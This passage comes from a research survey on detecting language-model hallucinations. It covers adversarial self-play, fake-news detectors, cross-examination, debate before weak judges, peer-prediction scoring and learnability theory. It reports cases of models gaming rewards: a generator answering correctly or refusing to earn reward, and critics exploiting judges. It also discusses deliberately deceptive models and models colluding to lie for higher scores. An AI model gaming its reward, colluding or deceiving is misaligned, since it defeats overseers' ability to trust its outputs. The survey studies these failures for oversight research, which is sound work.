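where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are the probabilities of $x$ in the training data and in the generator's output. A sentence that is four times as common in the training data as in the generator's output gets 0.8, whether or not it is true. A myth that people often repeat and the generator avoids would score close to 1. A true sentence in a style that only the generator uses would score close to 0. If the generator learns to match the data perfectly, $D^*$ is 1/2 for every sample and the discriminator can't detect anything.

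A discriminator could still pick up correctness indirectly if the human examples are mostly correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in *Right in the Right Way*, where they trained a model to repair faulty Python programs by rewarding repairs that a discriminator classified as human-written. The repairs became small, as human ones usually are, but no more of them worked. When the model earned this reward only for programs that passed their tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. In another experiment, a discriminator that compared human and generated stories relied heavily on their length. Damani and colleagues also cite RARO, a system in which a critic did replace the verifier, so the failure isn't inevitable.

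Research on fake news ran into the same problem earlier. According to *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), most studies of machine-generated news had treated all machine-written text as fake. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors disproportionately flagged machine-written news as fake, even when it was true. This bias was smaller when the training data also included true articles paraphrased by a language model, because the machine-written examples were then no longer all false.

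### How Hallucination Self-Play works

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write both the false and the faithful answers. The generator and detector start as copies of the same model, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the main experiments. The detector reads a document and an answer, then lists the parts of the answer that the document contradicts or doesn't support. An empty list means the detector judges the answer faithful.

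The detector first learns from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions in which people marked the hallucinated parts. One version of the detector lists the hallucinated parts directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. RAGTruth contains no examples of such reasoning, so Yang and colleagues had the base model write several attempts for each text and kept those that found every marked part.

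The generator then gets questions and passages from HotpotQA, with an instruction to write a plausible but incorrect answer. A frozen copy of the detector judges each answer ten times, with enough randomness that its verdicts can differ. If it catches the hallucination in a share $a$ of these runs, the generator's reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=0,\\ 1-a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

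An answer that the detector catches in 3 runs out of 10 gets a reward of 0.7. Answers that it always catches get no reward, and neither do answers that it never catches, because the aim is to produce errors that are hard to catch but still possible to learn from. For each question, training samples a group of answers and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

The detector then trains while the generator stays fixed. The generator writes new false answers, and the program keeps those that get a positive reward against the previous detector. The base model writes faithful answers to balance them, and the program filters these against HotpotQA's correct answers. The detector gets a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The next round begins with the improved detector.

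### What the rounds added

Yang and colleagues tested the detectors on RAGTruth's three tasks. The table shows averages across the tasks for detectors based on Qwen2.5-7B. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, human labels only | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| With reasoning, self-play round 1 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
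| With reasoning, self-play round 2 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| With reasoning, self-play round 3 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 |
| Without reasoning, human labels only | 77.4 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| Without reasoning, self-play round 1 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 80.5 |

After three rounds of self-play, the reasoning detector matched GPT-4o, which scored 74.5 when prompted to reason. But the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on the human labels, without reasoning or self-play. One round of self-play raised that score by 1.6 points, and the score of a similar detector based on Llama-3.1-8B by 1.1 points.

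Self-play used only question answering, but about three quarters of the reasoning detector's gain came from another task, describing structured data. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector's reasoning generalised. On the structured-data task, recall rose from 61.1% to 77.2% and precision fell from 88.3% to 86.1%, which implies that the detector caught 26% more hallucinated answers but raised about 54% more false alarms. At least part of the gain could therefore come from the detector flagging answers more readily.

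*SHAM-Bench* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. It found that fine-tuned detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data, regardless of the rate in the test data, and that a detector trained on RAGTruth flags too few hallucinations on some other benchmarks. Self-play trains on a balanced mix of false and faithful answers, which could by itself make a detector flag more answers. AUROC would show whether the detector had improved at telling false answers from faithful ones, but Yang and colleagues report each detector at a single setting.

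The evidence that the contest itself matters comes from LLM-AggreFact, a set of eleven faithfulness tests. Yang and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and compared the evolving generator with a fixed one, keeping the total amount of reinforcement learning the same. The scores are averages of macro-F1, which weights the F1 for hallucinated and faithful claims equally.

| | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
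|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving generator | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed generator | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

The two generators were almost equally useful in the first round. In the second, training against the fixed generator left the detector 8.9 points below its score before self-play. On one set of news summaries, the detector's score fell from 66.8 to 52.0. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed generator's errors become too easy, so the detector stops improving. That would explain a plateau, but not a large fall. The detector may have adapted too closely to one generator's habits and become worse at recognising other errors. The comparison gives only one score per setting, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

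### How the generator cheats

The generator earns a reward when the detector misses a hallucination, and the program assumes that every answer from the generator is a hallucination. The generator can therefore earn a reward by ignoring its instructions and answering correctly, because the detector usually passes a correct answer and the program counts this as a miss. The answer then enters the next detector's training data labeled "hallucinated", and that detector earns a reward for flagging a true statement.

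One of Yang and colleagues' prompts includes the question of when the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy died. The chemist was William Crookes, who died in 1919. The generator is supposed to give a wrong answer, such as 1905, and should earn nothing for the correct one. It could also avoid the question by saying that Crookes was a prominent chemist active in the mid-19th century.

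Yang and colleagues added two checks, which they call gates, to keep correct answers from earning the detector-based reward. An answer passes the first if it doesn't contain HotpotQA's correct answer. The program checks for the exact words, and the base model checks for other names for the same thing. An answer passes the second if it contains a named entity, such as a person or place, that appears in neither the question nor the passages. An answer must pass at least one gate to earn the reward; otherwise it earns zero.

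The first gate created a new shortcut because it also passes replies like "I don't know", which don't contain the correct answer. The generator learned to refuse or to give empty replies. Yang and colleagues added a penalty of −1 for these, using a keyword list to find refusals and the base model to find evasive answers.

They then removed each safeguard in turn and ran the generator on 500 held-out examples. They checked ten answers from each version by hand to measure how often it really hallucinated.

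| Version | Really hallucinated | Average reward | Answers kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 90% | 0.288 | 91 of 500 |
| No penalty for empty answers | 70% | 0.333 | 277 of 500 |
| No gates | 0% | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |
| Neither safeguard | 0% | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |

Without the gates, the generator had the highest reward but produced no hallucinations in the sample, so anyone who watched only the reward would have mistakenly concluded that training was going very well.

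Ten examples are enough to show that removing the gates was disastrous, but too few to measure the quality of the data precisely. A result of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. The difference between 90% and 70% is only two answers, so the evidence that the penalty improves the labels is weak. The penalty does greatly reduce the number of answers kept for training.

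The reward of 1.000 also doesn't fit the published formula, which should give zero to an answer that the detector never flags. With ten runs, the lowest catch rate above zero is 1 in 10, so the highest possible reward is 0.9. The ungated version may have used plain $1-a$, which would give the full reward to a correct answer that the detector never flags. If so, the published rule for $a=0$ removes part of the incentive to cheat, although a correct answer flagged once in ten runs would still earn 0.9.

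The gates can also mislabel answers. Suppose the passages give Crookes's date of death but don't mention London. "He died in London in 1919" is true, but it passes the second gate because London is a new name. It is then labelled hallucinated, which is correct if the label measures faithfulness to the passages but not if it measures factual correctness. "Crookes was Lamy's teacher and died in 1919" includes an invented claim about Lamy, but it fails both gates because it contains the correct answer and no new names. Training therefore doesn't reward the generator for producing false relations between people and things the passages mention, which were also a gap in Obeso and colleagues' probes.

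### How much of this is self-supervised

Yang and colleagues say that their method improves a small model "without external supervision". Several parts of it come from outside the two models:

- People marked the hallucinations in RAGTruth that the detector first learned from.
- HotpotQA's answer key decides which false answers pass the first gate, and also filters the faithful ones.
- The second gate uses a ready-made program from the software library spaCy to find names, and that program learned from text that people had annotated.
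- In the LLM-AggreFact experiment, the 4-billion-parameter detector learned from reasoning that the older 7-billion-parameter model had written.

The phrase is accurate in the narrower sense that nobody labels the new examples and no stronger model writes reasoning for the detector to copy. Yang and colleagues use the base model for the other checks to avoid outside help. Elsewhere they describe the method as working without external *rationale* supervision, which fits the main experiment much better.

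Scoring also requires human labels, which RAGTruth's annotators supply for the test set. There is no separate threshold to set, but training on equal numbers of false and faithful answers influences how readily the detector flags an answer, so the choice of mix partly serves as a threshold.

The answer key is the most important of these sources, because without the gates the contest produced no hallucinations in the sample. Any errors in the key also pass into the labels, and more rounds can't correct them because every round uses the same key.

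### Where other systems get their labels

*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar contest to detect fake news but has no gates. A generator rewrites real articles using one of five methods, such as swapping names, changing numbers or reversing an outcome. The label depends only on where the text came from, so an untouched article counts as real and every rewrite counts as fake.

After each round, a language model explains why the detector caught a rewrite and suggests improvements. In one example, the original article said the cause of an explosion was not yet known, and the rewrite blamed a faulty gas line and cited a city inspector. The language model advised the generator to "keep uncertainty if the investigation is ongoing". Following that advice would make the article more accurate, but RADAR would still label it fake. RADAR also uses the rewrites that look most real to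 the detector as examples for later ones, which could favour those that changed the least.

RADAR's results suggest that the detector learns something useful despite this risk. When it could compare articles with other news reports, its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.76, against 0.68 to 0.71 for detectors trained round by round on a fixed generator. On fake news from GPT-5.3 Instant, which the training hadn't used, it scored 0.69 to 0.70. But Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked whether the generated examples were plausible or had changed the facts as instructed, so the share of wrong labels in the training data is unknown.

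*FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids asking a model for a false claim. In one of its methods, GPT-4o writes a claim that depends on several facts in a document, then deletes one of those facts from the document. Suppose a document states that Ann founded a company and that the company bought a shipyard. The document supports the claim "A company that Ann founded bought a shipyard" until GPT-4o deletes the first fact. Because the claim is identical in both cases, a detector can't succeed by recognising the style of false claims. It could still learn to recognise edited documents, and the "unsupported" label is wrong if GPT-4o leaves another mention of the deleted fact in place.

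No model judges the claim in this method, so the labels don't depend on how well GPT-4o detects hallucinations. The method can only produce faithfulness labels, because deleting a sentence changes what the document supports but not whether the claim is true. Lei and colleagues also use questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, so their work again relies on answer keys.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data but filters it with a second model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think judges each example and explains its verdict, and the program discards the example if the verdict differs from the existing label. Without this filter, the detector's average score over twelve tests falls from 86.4 to 83.5. The filter removes some wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labelled examples that DeepSeek misjudges, which are likely to be the hard cases, and it keeps wrong labels that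 DeepSeek agrees with.

FaithLens is more accurate than Hallucination Self-Play on LLM-AggreFact. Yang and colleagues put the gap at 2 points, but they compare Hallucination Self-Play's average over eleven tests (84.4) with FaithLens's average over twelve (86.4). On the same eleven tests, FaithLens averages 86.8, so the gap is 2.4 points.

### Do invented errors resemble real ones?

Belikova and Rykov distinguish natural hallucinations, which a model produces in ordinary use, from synthetic ones, which someone creates on purpose. They also describe a middle category, in which researchers provoke real errors, for example by withholding a document the model needs. A developer can control the number of synthetic errors of each kind, but a detector may learn traces of how they were made. A good score on synthetic errors doesn't guarantee a good score on natural ones.

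Lei and colleagues measured one such difference by counting how many linked facts a reader needs to verify a claim. In a widely used synthetic dataset, a single fact was enough for 71% of supported claims. In answers that language models wrote in response to documents, the figure was 43% to 51%. A detector trained on the synthetic claims would have too few examples that require combining facts.

Gains can also be much larger on one benchmark than on others. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained a detector with 3 billion parameters on ready-made false answers from two benchmarks, moving from easy to hard. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 78% on MedHallu, the medical benchmark, but only from 73% to 77% on HaluEval. On three sets it hadn't trained on, average accuracy rose from 55% to 59%. Pandit and colleagues used another detector, MiniCheck, to sort the answers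 by difficulty, and they warn that its biases may have entered the training.

*HalluPeer* (2026) reports better transfer. Its detectors were trained only on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers. Changing the model that inserted the test errors made little difference, so the detectors hadn't simply learned patterns specific to Qwen's errors. People then searched 1,161 real reviews from another conference and found 20 genuine hallucinations. The best detector flagged all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to the other 1,141 reviews, the detector wrongly flagged about 252 of them, and only about 7% of its flags were correct.

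## Models that question and score one another

The generators in these contests write false answers on instruction. Other methods use a second model to test answers that the first gave without such instructions. In cross-examination, the second model questions the first and then gives a verdict. In debate, two models argue before a less knowledgeable judge. Peer prediction scores each answer by how well it predicts other models' answers, without asking any model for a verdict.

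### Cross-examination

In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee has made. The examiner writes questions about the claim, reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before declaring the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, which happened in 9–15% of examinations, the program rejects the claim. In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When asked who the Greek god of marriage is, it answers Hymenaeus and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage, so the examiner rejects the claim.

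The same model can be both examiner and examinee under different prompts, so the examiner doesn't need more knowledge than the examinee. ChatGPT examined each of its own TriviaQA answers three times and took the majority verdict. It caught 81% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% of the false claims, and 80% of the claims rejected this way were false.

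Cohen and colleagues give much of the credit to the follow-up questions, because GPT-3's F1 on one question set fell from 78 to 68 without them. But the 78 comes from a majority vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5. If the version without them was also a single examination, nearly all of the 10-point difference came from voting.

Contradictions appear only if the model's other beliefs conflict with its claim. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Asked for the number of vertices, it repeated its answer and added that three edges meet at each, which describes a cube. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given it other wrong answers. They suggest that the model had learned a set of false facts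 that agree with one another. This is the same problem as one model repeating an error, but across several related questions.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still recognise the better case.

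Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate between language models using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. They argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and a program marked quotations as verified if they appeared in the story. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

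Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser and 60% with no help. The figures for model judges were 76%, 54% and 48%. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model without access to the story found most convincing. This step made judges more accurate even though it used no answer key, whereas making a single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate.

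Debate helps partly because the judge can't see the story. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on similar experiments with human debaters, Bowman (2023) noted that if a debate runs long enough, the debaters eventually quote the whole story and the judge can ignore the arguments. Accuracy in those experiments reached about 84% after months of practice, but judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

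Two later experiments measured whether debate changes the minds of people who start with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles, and the debaters had sources to cite. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological developments as topics and gave the debaters no special access to the answers.

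| Study and judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |

Human judges in the second study improved greatly, but their accuracy started below chance. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and in a group of that size, a final accuracy of 58% could result from guessing. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, but that drop could be due to chance.

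Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used programming and logic problems, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer in three pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one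 good critique may be enough.

Elasky and colleagues measured the critic's advantage against known answers. An operator who has none can't easily find out whether the condition holds.

The assumption that truth is easier to defend also doesn't always hold. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models argued as persuasively for false claims as for true ones when listeners had little confidence in either. False claims were less persuasive mainly when listeners were already confident of the truth. A judge who needs a debate to settle a question is more likely to be unsure of the answer.

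Training can make matters worse, because a critic rewarded for convincing the judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to write and criticise solutions to mathematics problems for a weaker judge. Without a word limit, the critic learned to write at length and won almost every time. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for longer than without a critic. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key.

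Weak judges may do better when the models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check, and reports that this improves judge accuracy by 12.9% on average.

Debate between models doesn't help if both accept the same falsehood, because neither will dispute it. Researchers usually avoid this by assigning one debater the right answer, which requires knowing it in advance. When models discuss a question freely, they can lead one another into mistakes. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed discussions between models and attributed 65 to models reinforcing one another's false assumptions. In another 17, the right answer appeared in the discussion but the final step didn't select it.

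Carro and colleagues found a related problem among judges. They prompted copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold true or false beliefs and had them discuss a debate in panels of seven. Judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority adopted it 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed different models, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges with false beliefs may have followed their prompts more firmly, but mixing models clearly helped.

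### Scoring answers by what they predict

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is a method for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. Each person gives an answer and estimates how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% say yes and the average prediction was 20%, "yes" scores $\ln(0.30/0.20)=0.41$ and "no" scores $\ln(0.70/0.80)=-0.13$. People's estimates earn a separate score for accuracy. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about others, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than everyone else does. A person should therefore expect their sincere answer to be the one that is more common than predicted.

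Peer prediction methods, of which this is one, reward an answer for the information it gives about other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the principle to language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without any help and then after reading a second participant's answer. If reading it raises the estimate, the second participant earns credit. With answers $A_1,\dots,A_n$ and experts $j=1,\dots,m$, participant $s$ scores

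$$S_s=\sum_{t\ne s}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\ln \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\big].$$

The formula does not refer to a correct answer. Qiu and colleagues expect better answers to score higher because a participant who knows more can help predict those who know less. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but those others can rarely guess the solver's answer.

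Suppose three models name the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, though many people think it is Sydney. A single expert gives any participant a 60% chance of answering "Canberra" and a 40% chance of "Sydney". After reading one "Canberra", it raises the chance that another participant says the same to 80%. After reading one "Sydney", it raises the chance of another "Sydney" to 70%. When two models say "Canberra" and one says "Sydney", each "Canberra" scores

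$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}+\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}=0.29-0.69=-0.41$$

after rounding, and "Sydney" scores $2\ln(0.3/0.6)=-1.39$. The next table gives the scores for other combinations.

| Answers | Each "Canberra" scores | Each "Sydney" scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two "Canberra", one "Sydney" | −0.41 | −1.39 |
| One "Canberra", two "Sydney" | −1.39 | −0.13 |
| Three "Canberra" | 0.58 | |
| Three "Sydney" | | 1.12 |

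The answer that most models give wins, whether or not it is right. Three models that repeat the misconception about the capital score almost twice as much as three that name the correct one, because the expert assigns a lower probability to agreement on the rarer answer.

### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this score, building on a 2023 result by Schoenebeck and Yu. The theorem assumes that each participant has a personal answer and can report either that answer or a different one. It also assumes that all participants and experts have the same prior, meaning that they agree on how probable every combination of personal answers is. Under these assumptions, if everyone else is honest, no participant can raise its expected score by misreporting its answer, and no expert can raise its expected score by misreporting its probabilities.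 No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

The proof of the first part compares a participant's expected score when everyone is honest with its expected score when it lies and the others are honest. The first score minus the second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative. The second part holds because, in equilibrium, a participant's expected score measures how much information its answer and the others' answers carry about each other, and replacing personal answers by some rule can't increase that information.

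But "honest" here means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital is honest when it says so. The theorem therefore gives models a reason not to hide what they believe, which helps against deception but not against sincere false beliefs.

The result also allows ties. Suppose every participant swaps "true" and "false" in all its answers and the experts know it. The answers carry as much information about one another as before, so everyone's expected score stays the same. Contrast-consistent search has the same ambiguity.

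Models might also raise their scores by lying together. If three models agreed to always answer "Sydney", an expert that had learned this pattern would predict "Sydney" whether or not it had seen another model's answer, and the models' scores would be zero. An expert that still used the probabilities in the example would give each model a score of 1.12 every time, well above the average for honest answers. Qiu and colleagues show their experts three earlier questions with the participants' answers, which gives an expert some chance to learn such patterns. The theorem rules out a gain from lying only when the other participants are honest, and the paper leaves collusion as an open problem.

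Language models don't share one prior, so a second theorem lets priors differ. It assumes that participants' and experts' priors are independent draws from one distribution, and that the number of participants $n$ and the number of experts $m$ both satisfy

$$m,n\ \ge\ \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $I_0$ limits how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's, $L_0$ limits how far priors can differ, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. With probability $1-\delta$, a participant who is the only one to lie then gains at most $\epsilon$. For a four-option question on which nobody gives any option less than a 1% chance, meeting the condition for a maximum gain of 0.5 with 95% probability takes about 1,300 participants and the same number of experts. Smaller groups may work, since the condition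 is sufficient but not necessary, but the paper's main training experiment used only four participants and one expert.

### What the experiments measured

In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores to answers with low ones. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, about 60 times smaller than the Llama model. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training with scores from an ordinary judge model with 7 billion parameters.

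The damaged model had presumably kept much of its knowledge, so the training mainly had to make it use that knowledge again. Ordinary models, which hadn't learned to deceive, barely changed under the same training. The method therefore undid deliberate falsehoods, but there is little sign that it corrected unintentional errors.

In a second experiment, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered questions, and a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the answers. The larger models generally scored higher. A third set of experiments compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, and weak experts did surprisingly well. An ordinary judge did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert must rely more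 on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

Further experiments tested whether the score simply rewards agreement with an honest majority. The score still detected deception when the participants came from three model families and half of them were deceptive. But with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the copies were deceptive. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

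For detecting hallucinations, the more relevant test is whether high-scoring answers are correct. Averaged by subject, scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. On single answers, the correlation was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no label tend to be low, which is true but doesn't explain the negative sign.

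Qiu and colleagues advise trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible because the wrong expert can reverse the ranking, but it means that setting up the detector requires labels. They also needed outside standards to show that the method works: answer keys to measure accuracy, model size as a rough guide to quality, and their own instructions to the models to determine which answers were deceptive. So peer prediction can calculate a score without ground truth, but choosing the expert and knowing when to trust the score still depend on ground truth.

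### Errors that models share

All three methods are weakest when models make the same mistake, and good evidence suggests they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two large sets of multiple-choice results. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set and 60% on the other, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

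Models also make correlated errors when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected event surprises everyone, but that applies to people too.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

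$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the share only to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average correlations with one kind of probe, for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. The share of false claims that both probes accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Using models from different companies is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, and choosing a more accurate second model matters more.

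Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" can't both be true, so if two models accept both, they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues use the rate of such cases as a guaranteed minimum for shared error. In one setting, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could certify at least 11% without labels. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. A classifier trained on labelled examples found shared errors with an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar data, but 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

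## What can be proved about detection without labelled errors

Every detector described so far has weak points, and a better design might remove some of them. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from which data, can show whether a limit applies to every possible design. In 2025, Karbasi, Montasser, Sous and Velegkas proved that, under their definitions, a program that learns only from true statements can't detect hallucinations in general. They also proved that a very simple program can detect them if it is given labelled errors as well.

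### Detection as a guessing game

Suppose all possible statements are numbered and the true ones form a set $K$. The detector isn't given $K$, but it has a list of candidate sets $L_1,L_2,\dots$, one of which is $K$. The statements that a language model can produce form another set, $G$, which need not be on the list. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains any statement outside $K$.

The detector receives true statements one at a time. An imagined opponent chooses $K$ and the order of the statements. The opponent may repeat statements but must eventually present every member of $K$. After each example, the detector can check finitely many statements to see whether the model could produce them and which candidates contain them. It then gives a verdict on the whole model, and nobody tells it whether the verdict was right. It succeeds if, for every possible $K$, $G$ and order, there is a time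 $t^*$ such that

$$d_t=\mathbf{1}[G\subseteq K]\quad\text{for every } t>t^*.$$

Here $d_t$ is the verdict after $t$ examples, and 1 means "does not hallucinate". The detector may be wrong any finite number of times, and it isn't required to detect when it has reached $t^*$.

Suppose the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., and $L_i$ contains the multiples of $i$. If $K$ is the even numbers, a model that produces only multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, but one that produces multiples of 3 does. A detector can handle this list by guessing that $K$ consists of the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. The smallest member of $L_i$ is $i$, so the guess is right from the moment $i$ appears. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this list as an example for which no detector exists, though the mistake doesn't affect their theorems.

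### Detecting is as hard as identifying

E. Mark Gold introduced the problem of finding $K$ itself in 1967, calling it identification in the limit. A learner sees examples of an unknown set and names a candidate after each one, and it succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right set. The first theorem in the 2025 paper states that a list of candidates allows hallucination detection exactly when it allows identification.

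The multiples example shows one direction of the proof. Suppose a program can identify $K$. After $t$ examples, the detector takes the program's current guess and checks the first $t$ statements in the numbering. If the model can produce one that is not in the guess, the detector reports that the model hallucinates. Once the guess has settled on $K$, a model that does not hallucinate passes every check, while one that does fails once the checks reach the first false statement it can produce.

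The other direction turns a detector into a program that finds $K$. After $t$ examples, this program takes the first $t$ candidates and discards any that don't contain all $t$ examples. It runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if the candidate were a language model, and guesses the first one that the detector passes.

Suppose $K$ is fifth on the list. Each of the four candidates before it either lacks some true statement or contains all of $K$ and something more. If a candidate lacks a true statement, the program discards it when that statement appears. If it contains more than $K$, it is a hallucinating model, and the detector eventually flags it permanently. The detector also eventually passes $K$, so from some point on the program guesses the fifth candidate every time.

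In 1980 Dana Angluin established which lists allow identification. Each candidate $L_i$ must have a finite set of members $T_i$, called a tell-tale, such that no candidate $L_j$ satisfies

$$T_i\subseteq L_j\subsetneq L_i.$$

The condition guards against guessing too large a set. If $K$ lies strictly inside the learner's guess, no true example will contradict it. But once the learner has seen all of $T_i$, it can safely guess $L_i$, because no smaller candidate inside $L_i$ fits the examples. For the multiples of $i$, the tell-tale is $\{i\}$, since any candidate that contains $i$ also contains every multiple of $i$.

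### A list with no detector

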